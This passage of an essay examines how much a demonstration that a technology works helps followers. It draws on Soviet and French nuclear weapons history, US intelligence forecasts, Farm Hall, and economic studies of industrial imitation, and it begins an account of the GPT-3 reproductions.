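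Hiroshima may also have changed Stalin's motives more than his beliefs. Holloway thinks Stalin knew a good deal about the American project, and was shocked by how destructive the bomb was and by the Americans' use of it. Stalin feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the post-war settlement. A government can want a weapon much more because a rival has one, even if it never doubted that the weapon would work. Hiroshima changed both his beliefs and his motives, so we can't tell from the decree of 20 August how much each change contributed to it.

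The timing doesn't separate them either. At the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Three Soviet participants later recalled Stalin saying that the Soviet project would have to speed up. If they were right, he began to react after a successful test but before the public demonstration. The writer in The New York Review of Books heard a similar story from a Russian historian who had been at Potsdam, but gave it little weight because the historian's book contained many serious errors.

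Zhang notes that the demonstration also made the stolen reports more valuable, because after August 1945 they described designs that had worked. Before then, an official who feared disinformation had reason to doubt both that a bomb was possible and that the details were right. As in the ten-approach example, part of the saving depended on having both the proof and the reports.

Knowing that a bomb could work may have helped the scientists too, though the effect is hard to measure. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, calls this knowledge an "incalculable advantage". Presumably it helped when things went wrong. The first production reactor had to close for repairs and the enrichment plants were years late, but nobody had to wonder whether these failures meant that a bomb was impossible.

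### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the American government published an official account of the project by Henry Smyth, a physicist at Princeton. The Smyth Report explained which methods of producing bomb material had worked, including making plutonium in graphite reactors and enriching uranium by diffusion or electromagnetic separation, but it did not mention implosion. It was an outline, which is below the parts of a recipe that Fuchs had supplied on the ladder of information.

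Kurchatov had been comparing these routes for two years by then, so the report can't have given him many new ideas. But it officially confirmed which routes had worked at full scale, and he no longer had to rely on spies alone for that information. The New York Review of Books mentions in passing that the report was among the sources that helped Soviet scientists choose between possibilities.

Publication probably mattered more for people lower in the project. As the project grew from a thousand people to hundreds of thousands, it needed engineers who understood the work in general terms, and most of them could not see the spies' reports. A Russian translation of the Smyth Report came out in 1946, and managers could share it freely. But nobody seems to have estimated how much time this saved. The report's effect is harder to isolate than that of Hiroshima or Fuchs's espionage, because the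 Soviet Union already had so much secret information.

### Uranium and plutonium set the pace

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its uranium. It had not searched systematically at home, and it learned only in 1946 how large the deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany were. American policy made the shortage worse. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secured 97% of the world's known supply. According to Steury, American ore could contain 50% uranium or more, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore with 1 or 2%.

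In 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the German town of Neustadt. Khariton told Holloway that, according to Kurchatov, the find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Some estimates credit all of Fuchs's spying with saving the same amount of time. Soviet officials also brought in German specialists, including Nikolaus Riehl, who helped set up the production of uranium metal and was the only German made a Hero of Socialist Labour for his part in the bomb.

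The experimental reactor started in December 1946. The first production reactor followed in June 1948, but technical problems interrupted its operation, and the team could not test a bomb until it had enough plutonium. Enrichment took even longer, although Kurchatov had chosen the right method, diffusion, in 1943. Holloway says that the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Zhang dates a first batch to 1947, but the plants he describes were not delivering on an industrial scale until the end of 1950.

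The project's schedule shows how much work remained once the design was known. Kurchatov at first expected to have a bomb in 1947, but Beria had to tell Stalin that the scientists couldn't meet that date, and further delays followed. The bomb was about two years late, though Americans were still astonished at how fast the Soviet Union had built it.

The first American reactor started on 2 December 1942, and the first American test took place on 16 July 1945, about 31 months later. The Soviet Union took about 32 months to get from its first reactor to its first test, even though its scientists knew throughout this stage that a bomb would work and had a description of one that had worked.

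The information may still have helped in those 32 months. The Soviet Union was poorer, much of its western territory was in ruins, and its ore was worse, so without the information it might have taken much longer than the Americans. The New York Review of Books makes this argument about the whole crash programme, which took about as long as the Manhattan Project despite a much weaker industrial base. But the comparison does show that the information could not remove the need for the physical work. Gordin adds that no later country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did.

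### How much time espionage saved

Estimates of the time the spies saved have varied little since 1950. In November of that year Gordon Dean, who chaired the United States Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. According to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), Flerov said decades later that the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most". He added that Soviet scientists still had to work everything out and make the reactors, plutonium and explosives themselves. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, also puts the saving at a year or two. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone.

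Dean, an American official, might have wanted to blame treason for the loss of the monopoly, while Flerov, a Soviet physicist, might have wanted credit for Soviet physics. Their agreement despite these opposing motives is some evidence for the figure. But neither explained how he arrived at it, and "a year or two" had circulated for decades by the time Flerov spoke.

The estimate usually associated with Holloway is higher. It appears in Carnegie Quarterly, where Barry Rosenberg, writing about Holloway's book, reports that on the best estimates the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. The first Soviet test was in 1949, so this implies a saving of roughly two to three years. In the 2018 interview, Holloway says that Soviet scientists "could have proceeded—though I think more slowly" without the intelligence, but he gives no number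 of years.

If espionage saved one or two years, the four-year crash programme would otherwise have taken five or six, so espionage cut the time by between a fifth and a third. On Holloway's dates, it cut the time by a third or somewhat more. These are large savings, but most of the four years would have been necessary anyway. The fractions also measure time, not money. A longer search would have cost more, but the Soviet Union would have needed the uranium mines, reactors and plants in either case.

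The scientists and the intelligence officers later argued over who deserved the credit. Some former officers claimed in the early 1990s that their information had produced the bomb. Khariton and Smirnov rejected this in *The Khariton version*. According to History Today, the scientists admitted that the reports had kept them off false trails but said they still had many questions to solve. Zhang similarly concludes from the documents that the Soviet Union could have done all the research alone, but with much more time and money.

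The best evidence that Soviet scientists did not depend on Fuchs for their understanding of the physics is the improved bombs they tested in the autumn of 1951. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American plutonium design in 1949 because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. One of the 1951 bombs weighed half as much as the American design and was twice as powerful, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces the White House statement of 3 October announcing that another Soviet explosion had taken place.

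The 1951 test is weaker evidence than some writers assume that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by that year without spies. By then the designers had built and tested the American design and had two more years of plutonium production behind them. Spies had also continued to help. Zhang describes a 1948 report on several types of American bomb, including ones that combined plutonium and uranium, as one of the Soviet bombs of 1951 did. Kurchatov praised the report, though he thought his own proposed design was more efficient. So "their own design" is a fair description only if it allows for some foreign help.

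The Soviet enrichment timeline separately suggests that 1951 or 1952 is about right. Holloway says that if the Soviet Union had had enriched uranium earlier, its first bomb would have used the simpler gun method instead of implosion. By 1951 it had that uranium, so it might have been able to build a bomb without plutonium or the implosion design. But spies had also helped with enrichment, so a project without any espionage might have had the uranium later.

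All these estimates assume that, without the spies, Stalin would still have begun a crash programme after Hiroshima in August 1945, with the Smyth Report in print and every scientist sure that a bomb would work. Nobody has offered a comparable estimate for a Soviet Union that had Fuchs's reports but had never seen a bomb explode. The closest evidence comes from 1941 to 1945, when the project had much of the intelligence but was still no bigger than a laboratory. If it had stayed that size, the delay would have been much longer than two years, but we don't know how long Stalin would have kept it so small after the war.

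Weapons and Warfare repeats Wiener's view that the real secret was whether a bomb was possible at all. This is at least partly right about why Stalin committed, subject to the doubt about his motives. But his scientists had largely answered that question by 1944. They still needed a design, which spies supplied, and uranium and plutonium, which they had to find and make.

### American forecasts of the Soviet bomb

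American forecasters had to judge how much a demonstration would help the Soviet Union while it was still working on its own bomb. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw the wartime project from Washington, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that any country with good scientific and technical resources could reach the United States' then-current position in three or four years. Groves thought it would take much longer. Gordin collected Groves's forecasts and many of the others below, and Steury traced those of the CIA.

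| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Three to four years to reach the American position of 1944 | 1947–48, for that position |
| Groves | September 1945 | Seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps six years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
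| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years | 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 1950–53 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | At least four years, possibly after 1970 | 1952 or later |
| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 1953 |

Bush and Conant's forecast came closest. In September 1944 the United States was about ten months from a test, so adding those months to their three or four years gives a bomb between mid-1948 and mid-1949. But their forecast applied to any capable country that set out to catch up, and the Soviet Union did not begin its crash programme until August 1945. Counted from then, the forecast would have been nearly right or up to ten months too long.

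Almost all the other forecasts were too long, and people with more access to secrets tended to make the longer ones. Gordin explains this partly by Groves's knowledge that he controlled nearly all the known uranium. Groves also thought the main obstacle was industry, while the scientists thought it was physics, which they knew their Soviet colleagues could master.

Gordin argues that Groves was right to expect uranium shortages and weak industry to slow the Soviet project more than anything else. Groves's mistake was to assume a normal economy. Stalin could take industrial equipment from Central and Eastern Europe, impose shortages on civilians and put prisoners to work in the mines. The scientists did not foresee this either. Their forecasts were better partly because they gave less weight to the problems that Stalin overcame by force, and not only because they were right about the value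 of knowledge. The forecasters also failed to take account of Soviet spies in the American project.

The CIA had evidence that should have corrected its view of Soviet uranium. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only three to five tons a year, and the only plausible use for the amount sent to the Soviet Union was to produce uranium metal. Steury reports that it was enough for as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that such a large programme was impossible because pre-war geological surveys showed too little ore.

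On 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, US intelligence analysts repeated their forecast that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Burr found in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that they gave the same date again after the test, three days before Truman announced on 23 September that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb.

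The analysts made their most accurate forecast by using the American project as their timetable, though Steury blames them for doing so because it ignored what the Soviet Union had gained from spies, publications, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb would work. In June 1947 they assumed, as a worst case, that the Soviet Union had just reached the stage of the first American reactor and would continue at the American pace, which gave January 1950 as the earliest date for a bomb. The Soviet reactor had already been running since December 1946. With that starting date, the same calculation would have given July 1949, a month before the actual test.

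## Weapons programmes that had the demonstration but less of the method

The Soviet Union had so much stolen information about the fission bomb that it is hard to tell how much the news of Hiroshima helped by itself. A group of captured German physicists had only the news of the attack and what they already knew. The hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that needs a fission bomb to set it off, provides a longer test. Four countries followed the United States in building one, with very different amounts of help.

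### Farm Hall, August 1945

From July 1945 to January 1946, the Allies held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. Most of the scientists had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project, in which Werner Heisenberg was the most influential scientist. Shortly before dinner on 6 August, a British officer told Otto Hahn, who had helped discover nuclear fission, that the BBC had announced the dropping of an atomic bomb. Hahn told the others at dinner.

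Heisenberg said he didn't believe a word of the news about the atomic bomb, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*. His protégé Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker doubted that the weapon had anything to do with uranium, and Hahn said he had thought a bomb was another twenty years away. Bernstein and Cassidy's *Bomb Apologetics* reproduces a passage in which Heisenberg suggested that some American dilettante had fooled the authorities.

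Their disbelief ended when they heard the official announcement on the nine o'clock news. They immediately began guessing how the Allies had obtained the material, and one of the methods the chemist Paul Harteck proposed was one the Americans had used. They also discussed the size of the American project, which Harteck said had employed a hundred times as many people as theirs.

Late that night, Heisenberg admitted to Hahn that he had never worked out how much material a bomb needed, because he had never believed that anyone could get it pure enough. He then tried to work it out and got both the method and the arithmetic wrong. Bernstein and Cassidy show that without the arithmetic error, his method would have given a bomb too heavy for any aircraft of the war. An aircraft had just dropped one, so with correct arithmetic he would have seen that the method was wrong. After another week of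 thought, he outlined a proper calculation in a lecture to his colleagues on 14 August.

Heisenberg had left the question alone for years, but he returned to it within hours of learning that someone had built a bomb. The news led him to reconsider an approach he had dismissed because of a mistaken belief, rather than helping him rule out others.

The German physicists had doubted their ability to build a bomb during the war more than they had doubted that one was possible. In June 1942 they told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that it would take at least three to five years with the resources they had. At Farm Hall, Harteck said they had known it could be done with enough material, and his colleague Erich Bagge said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, "all physicists would have had their heads cut off". Hiroshima therefore mainly changed their view of what building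 a bomb would take and whether a government would pay for it.

Historians disagree about whether Heisenberg changed his mind. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, Holloway describes Thomas Powers's argument that Heisenberg had known the right answer all along and hidden it to keep a bomb from Germany. Others think he never saw the answer, or never made the effort to find it. The physicist Klaus Gottstein argues, sympathetically, that Heisenberg did not calculate a precise figure because he thought a bomb impracticable during the war, and that he was relieved to be spared a moral choice. Bernstein and Cassidy find it absurd that he would have hidden his knowledge from Hahn in a private conversation. The recordings support them, since he had little reason to give wrong answers to a friend who was glad that Germany had failed. His colleagues' remarks about their earlier beliefs are less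 reliable, because within a day some were claiming they had never wanted to build a bomb.

Heisenberg's lecture didn't require a demonstration either. Physicists in Britain and the Soviet Union had made similar estimates before anyone had built a bomb. Hiroshima gave him a reason to spend a week on a calculation he could have done in 1940. We can't tell how much time the demonstration would have saved a German project, because the physicists at Farm Hall built nothing and, as Bernstein and Cassidy point out, had left all the really hard problems unsolved.

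### Four countries follow the American hydrogen bomb

The United States tested a hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952. The intervals below use test dates from Pierre Billaud, a physicist who ran the main French weapons-design laboratory, at Limeil near Paris, from 1962 to 1966.

| Country | First hydrogen bomb test | Years after the American test | Years after its own first fission test |
|---|---|---|---|
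| United States | November 1952 | – | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1953 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Britain | May 1957 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| China | June 1967 | 14.6 | 2.7 |
| France | August 1968 | 15.8 | 8.5 |

China and France look slow when timed from the American hydrogen bomb test, partly because neither had a fission bomb until the 1960s. For these two, it is better to count from their own fission tests, since they knew throughout that a hydrogen bomb would work. By this measure, China was the fastest of the five countries. France took more than a year longer than the United States, which had to find out whether the weapon was possible.

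The bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1953, nine months after the American test, was an original Soviet design rather than a quick copy, according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*. Its designers learned nothing of interest from the American test and did not arrive at the idea behind the successful American design until early 1954. The American test did make the Soviet effort more urgent.

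Espionage started the Soviet hydrogen bomb work but also misdirected it. Klaus Fuchs had passed on early American ideas that turned out to be wrong, and Soviet physicists pursued one of them in vain until 1954. In May 1952 Hans Bethe predicted that a programme based on Fuchs's information would fail as the American one had. The reports still had some value. German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons scientist whose research Holloway summarises, concluded that by 1950 espionage and independent work had given the Soviet Union as many ideas as the United States had.

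The British date is uncertain. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, argues that one of the supposed hydrogen bombs Britain tested in 1957 was very probably a large fission bomb, and RUSI's *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy* says that the government prematurely celebrated the results of the May test. The 4.5 years in the table are therefore a minimum, though Britain spent less time than that on the work because it started its programme only in 1954. It wanted its own demonstration partly to persuade the United States to resume cooperation on nuclear weapons.

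### The French search

After France's first fission test in February 1960, its weapons scientists expected to build a hydrogen bomb next. They had several advantages over the Americans of 1948. They knew that such bombs worked, they knew some general facts about them, and they had powerful American computers. They also knew roughly how large and heavy the American weapons stationed in Europe were. They therefore knew more than that the bomb was possible, but Billaud recalls that the information was "so sibylline that we did not know what to do with it".

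The French scientists started with the same idea as everyone else, and their calculations gave poor results. In 1965 the head of the branch responsible for the problem asked for all the laboratory's computing power to write a better simulation program. Billaud thought they were missing a concept that better software would not supply, and he removed the branch head. Late that year Billaud proposed a new approach himself, but he could not convince his staff and dropped it.

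France had also not equipped itself to analyse the fallout from other countries' tests, and Billaud believed that doing so would have provided useful information. How much a follower learns from a demonstration depends partly on its instruments. The Americans, British and Soviets could tell from the fallout of French tests that France was making no real progress.

Billaud lost his post in 1966. In January 1967 he set out his neglected idea in a long report, which revived discussion at the laboratory. In early April Michel Carayol, an engineer there, found the missing part of the solution and described it in a short note, but hardly anyone took it up. Luc Dagens, who led the research, told Billaud that it must work and then went back to his own designs. Billaud himself was put off by how unconventional it looked. Nobody in charge realised that France had found the right approach.

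### The hint from London

William Cook had directed British research on the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. In early 1967 he approached the French military attaché in London, André Thoulouze, and told him the French should look for something simpler. Billaud does not connect this remark with Carayol's idea.

In early September, about twenty French scientists met to choose designs for the following summer's tests. The head of research, Jean Viard, scheduled two designs by Dagens and one by Carayol. On 19 September Thoulouze brought more specific information from Cook, and the deputy head of the weapons directorate recognised at once that it matched Carayol's note. Two days later the directorate switched its test programme to Carayol's approach. The first device worked on 24 August 1968, eleven months after Cook's information arrived, and a second worked two weeks later.

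Billaud says that without Carayol's note the French would have struggled to understand the hint and might have suspected a trick. Because the note and the hint agreed, the French trusted both, but they still prepared a third device in case the British had misled them. Beria had feared similar deception, but he had no independent result to check his spies' reports against.

French accounts differ on how much the hint mattered. The weapons directorate's official history, CEA/DAM (2025), attributes the solution to physics and laboratory work and does not mention Britain. In 1996 the magazine *Le Nouvel Observateur* ran the story under a headline about how France stole the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Billaud denies that there was a theft and estimates that the hint saved one or two months. He argues that Carayol's design was already on the schedule, and that early calculations would soon have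 shown Dagens's designs to be inefficient.

He had some reason to play down British help, since his own idea was part of the solution and he was disputing credit for the bomb with another scientist, Robert Dautray. He also missed the meeting on 19 September and relied on Viard's account of it. But he named Cook in print, which he would hardly have done if he had wanted to hide the British contribution.

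His estimate may be right about the work but understate the delay. He thinks that without the hint, the team would first have tested the principle in a smaller device. CEA/DAM records that France cancelled all its 1969 tests for financial reasons. A team that missed the summer of 1968 might therefore have had to wait until 1970. President Charles de Gaulle, who wanted the bomb, left office in 1969. His prime minister and successor, Georges Pompidou, had said privately in 1966 that if France had not reached that level by 1970, too bad. But the government might have found the money for tests in 1969 if the bomb had still been unproven.

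### Low priority or a hard search

France may have been slow simply because its government didn't much want a hydrogen bomb. The Defence Ministry repeatedly refused to pay for research on one. In 1961 the directorate proposed a hydrogen bomb for France's future submarines, but the armed forces preferred a different weapon. De Gaulle showed little impatience in 1962 when a minister gave 1970 as a possible date for a first test, and in 1963 he confirmed the armed forces' choice.

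CEA/DAM and Billaud both emphasise this lack of support. They speak for the people who would otherwise get the blame, but de Gaulle agreed. After visiting Limeil in January 1966, he said that nobody could have expected the scientists to be more determined than the authorities.

By then de Gaulle had changed his mind because of China, which had tested a fission bomb in 1964 and seemed likely to reach the hydrogen bomb first. On 10 January 1966 he demanded a French test by 1968 and asked whether France would be the only one of the five nuclear powers without the weapon. He had long known that a hydrogen bomb would work, so China's progress changed only his motive. In Stalin's case, after Hiroshima, a change in motive is much harder to separate from a change in belief about feasibility.

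Low priority can explain much of the delay before 1966, but the search still took a long time after that. Carayol had his idea about 15 months after de Gaulle's demand, and the successful test came 16 months later, partly because his note was neglected for five months. In January 1950, President Truman had ordered work on the American hydrogen bomb to proceed. Holloway dates the key American idea to about March 1951, some 14 months later, and the test came about 20 months after that. The French took about as long to find the approach as the Americans had, even though the Americans did not know whether one existed.

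The comparison is rough because France had less money but better computers, and scientists in both countries had thought about the problem before they were ordered to work on it. French researchers also worked under threats of dismissal, and the 1966 budget still contained no money for hydrogen bomb research. Perhaps knowing that the bomb was possible made up for some of these disadvantages, but it's hard to see anything like Wiener's fifty per cent in these dates. The French were certain from the start that the bomb could be built, so only pruning could have shortened their search.

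Cook's hint saved the French little work because Carayol had found the approach five months before. If they had known the approach in 1961, they could have avoided most of the search and saved years. A shortage of highly enriched uranium might still have held them back, since France did not produce its first ingot until 1967, according to CEA/DAM.

Not knowing the method also contributed to the low priority the government gave the hydrogen bomb. CEA/DAM says the armed forces chose the other weapon for the submarines because it seemed easier to achieve at the time. If the directorate had had a credible outline of how to build a hydrogen bomb, it might have persuaded them to choose that instead.

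## Studies of industrial imitation and simultaneous invention

Few countries have built nuclear weapons, and most did so under unusual pressure. Many more firms have copied other firms' products, and economists have asked them what they spent. A firm that copies a product already on sale knows from the start that it can be made, so the firm's costs give some idea of how much that knowledge can save.

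### What imitators spent

The economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, made the first attempt to measure this cost in 1981. They collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States, choosing the firms and products more or less at random. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firms estimated what imitation would take.

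Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that imitation cost, on average, about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. For about half the products, however, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the innovation. For about one product in seven, it cost at least as much. The imitations in this last group were not better products, but in many cases the innovator had know-how from making related products, which patents do not disclose and outsiders could not easily acquire.

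Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, defines imitation cost to include applied research, product specification, a pilot plant or prototype, investment in plant and equipment, and the start-up of manufacturing and marketing. The 65% therefore combines search cost with execution cost. Much of the variation between products depended on the share of the innovator's costs spent on research. Presumably imitators saved most where they had the most research to skip, as in the ten-approach example.

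Imitation time runs from the start of the imitator's own research to the launch of its product. It leaves out the time the imitator took to decide to start, so we can't use the 70% figure to tell whether a demonstration makes firms commit sooner. Earlier commitment was the clearest change in the Soviet project after Hiroshima.

The firms also estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%, and by about 30% for prescription drugs. But for two unpatented products, they thought a patent would have made imitation cheaper and quicker, because the innovator would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret. In those two cases at least, hiding the method made imitation slower and more expensive even after rivals knew the product existed.

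### How soon rivals find out

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to measure how quickly rivals learn about a firm's plans and technology. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a product or process within 12 to 18 months of that decision, and they generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year. He considered the rapid spread of technology through informal channels one reason firms have trouble keeping the benefits of their innovations.

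The first of these results makes it harder to isolate the effect of a demonstration. If a product takes three years to develop, rivals have probably known about the attempt for more than a year by the time it goes on sale. They learn from the launch that the attempt succeeded, but they may have raised their estimate of its chances, and begun work themselves, long before.

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, compared the ways firms learn about each other's technology. In their questionnaire, often called the Yale survey, 650 senior research managers in 130 lines of business rated each way from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

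| Way of learning about a rival's technology | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research and development | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Reverse engineering | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Licensing | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Hiring the innovator's research staff | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Patent disclosures | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Conversations with the innovator's employees | 3.6 | 3.6 |

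Hiring a rival's staff ranked in the middle, but its value varied by industry. For new products, a fifth of industries rated it 5.0 or higher and another fifth rated it 2.8 or lower. A firm's own research had the highest average rating, which suggests that followers usually had to do many experiments themselves even with the other channels available. One manager told Levin and his colleagues that this work need not be wasteful, since learning what a competitor has done can help a firm's research in other areas.

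### The cost of duplicating major and typical innovations

The Yale survey also asked managers what it would typically cost to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to significantly affect the market. They gave the cost as a percentage of the innovator's research and development (R&D) spending. The table shows how many of 127 industries had a median answer in each range for new products.

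| Type of new product | Up to 50% | 51–75% | 76–100% | Over 100% | Timely duplication impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 5 | 17 | 63 | 30 | 12 |
| Major, unpatented | 18 | 58 | 40 | 7 | 4 |
| Typical, patented | 20 | 64 | 32 | 9 | 2 |
| Typical, unpatented | 67 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

The most common answer in the Yale survey was that duplicating a major unpatented product would cost between half and three-quarters of what the innovator spent on R&D. Mansfield's similar figure of 65% compares total costs, including factories and marketing. The Yale figures are also opinions about typical cases, and managers in the same industry disagreed so much about costs that the differences between industries were not statistically significant at the 1% level.

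Major innovations cost more to duplicate, relative to the innovator's R&D cost, than typical ones. If imitators saved money mainly by knowing that an innovation was feasible, we might expect major innovations to be relatively cheaper to duplicate, since their feasibility was presumably most in doubt beforehand. This is only weak evidence against a large benefit from knowing that something is possible, because major innovations are probably also harder to carry out, and the innovator's R&D cost may not include other firms' earlier failed attempts.

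In most industries, duplicating a major innovation took one to three years. Levin and colleagues note that in nine of the ten industries in Mansfield's survey, the median respondent said rivals usually knew how a new product worked within six to twelve months. Rivals therefore seem to have understood many products well before they could sell their own versions.

The managers usually estimated that only three to five firms in their industry could duplicate a major innovation at all, compared with six to ten for a typical one. Wiener, by contrast, expected followers to succeed "anywhere in the world".

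### How much the existence proof can explain

Mansfield's imitators saved 35% on average, less than Wiener's 50%, even though they had much more than an existence proof. They could buy the product and take it apart, read any patents and hire people who had worked on it. Knowing that the product was possible can explain only part of what they saved, so it reduced their costs by at most 35% on average.

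That limit assumes that without the example, the imitator would have spent about as much as the innovator did. A less capable firm might have spent twice as much, say 200 units to the innovator's 100. If it spent 100 on its copy instead, Mansfield's ratio would show no saving, although the firm had saved half. This may be true of some of the products that were no cheaper to imitate, since the imitators lacked the innovator's know-how.

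Savings also depend on how well a firm uses other people's work. Mansfield's *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* found that Japanese firms developed new products and processes faster and more cheaply than American firms, but only when they built on technology from outside the firm.

The 35% also leaves out the money saved by avoiding impossible projects, which was the main saving from the feasibility update in the ten-approach example. Mansfield compared successful products with their imitations, so his sample excludes firms that spent years on something nobody could make and firms that never started because the goal seemed hopeless. His figures therefore limit how much an existence proof saves on a project that would have succeeded anyway, but not its value to a firm deciding whether to begin.

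### Inventions made more than once

The second firm may have been working on the same idea before the first firm launched its product, although Mansfield and the Yale group treated it as an imitator. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

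In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries with a single discoverer are the exceptions that need explaining. He argued that many of these are credited to one person because other scientists gave up, or didn't publish, when they heard that someone else had already made the discovery. If he was right, a demonstration can remove the evidence of what would have happened without it, because people who were about to succeed stop work.

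This makes it hard to measure how much a demonstration helped. Suppose a follower launches its product nine months after the leader. If it would otherwise have needed three years, the demonstration saved it more than two years. If it was already ten months from finishing, the demonstration saved it one month at most. Cottier faces this problem with GPT-3 and tries to estimate how soon another laboratory would have discovered it independently.

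Typical imitation times roughly indicate whether a rival began work before the leader's launch. The Yale managers' median estimate of the time needed to duplicate a major unpatented product was less than six months in only 3 of 129 industries. A rival that releases such a product within six months of the leader therefore probably began before the launch. It may still have been responding to a rumour that the leader was trying, rather than to a demonstration, since development decisions leak within 12 to 18 months.

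Dates can also mislead when someone announces a discovery long after making it. *Progression of the Inevitable* recounts that Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book on population by Thomas Malthus, and that Darwin published only when Wallace's discovery provoked him to. Darwin had worked out the idea about twenty years earlier, so Wallace's work affected when he announced the theory but did not help him find it. Similarly, a company that releases a system soon after a rival may have already had it ready and lost its reason to wait.

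Critics of these lists object that many of the "multiples" were different inventions. A list might count the American and Soviet hydrogen bombs of 1952 and 1953 as one invention, although their designs differed. This matters less if we only want to know whether the capability would have appeared anyway, because a second invention that does the job equally well by different means would have provided it if the first had failed. But a second invention that does the job much less well is poor evidence that the first was about to appear anyway.

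The lists also don't count inventions that had only one inventor, so we can't tell from 148 multiples how common multiples are. Merton's explanation for single discoveries partly answers this, but it is hard to test because it lets him count a discovery with one discoverer as a multiple that someone cut short. The lists show that simultaneous invention happens often enough to be a serious explanation for any quick follower, but not how likely it is in a particular case.

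### Drugs, chemicals, electronics and AI models

Mansfield's industries differ from AI in how much a rival can learn from the product itself. At one extreme, a useful new drug is hard to find, but Mansfield notes that without patents, an imitator could often work out its composition and start producing it fairly quickly and cheaply. Customers of a closed AI model can use its outputs for distillation, but the outputs don't reveal its parameters or how the developer trained it.

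A training method is more like a chemical manufacturer's process, which stays inside the plant. The Yale managers thought reverse engineering was less effective for processes than for products, and they rated secrecy as better protection for processes (4.3) than for products (3.6). This suggests a follower in AI saves less by examining the leader's product than Mansfield's imitators did, at least when the leader publishes nothing.

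Electronics is a closer match to AI in other respects. Patents did little to raise the cost of imitation there, and firms built on each other's advances. Guided missiles and some industrial machinery, however, were very expensive to duplicate even though patents on them were weak. Levin and colleagues presume that the products' complexity made reverse engineering costly.

Execution costs also differ. Mansfield's figures included factories and marketing, while a follower in AI pays mainly for computing, which it can rent and use again for its next model. Waiting also saves the follower money, because the same performance takes less compute each year. A firm copying a chemical or a machine had no obvious equivalent to this trend. Being unable to inspect a rival's model raises the cost of imitation in AI relative to Mansfield's 65%, while published papers, distillation and falling compute requirements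 lower it.

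## The reproductions of GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

On 28 May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Earlier models usually needed extra training to do a particular task well, but GPT-3 could often do a task after reading a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. It translated, answered questions, unscrambled words and did three-digit arithmetic this way.

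GPT-3 used the general design of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but was more than a hundred times larger. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers had published scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's errors fall as parameters, data and compute increase. The GPT-3 paper then gave the model's architecture and its hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. OpenAI did not release the trained model, the training code or the software for spreading the work over many chips.

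Groups trying to reproduce GPT-3 therefore had a demonstration, a good outline of the method and part of the full recipe. The demonstration and the outline are hard to separate, because the method was largely to make GPT-2 much larger. Anyone who knew that had most of the idea, whereas the French physicists who knew that hydrogen bombs worked still had to find the principle behind them.

### Ten models that followed

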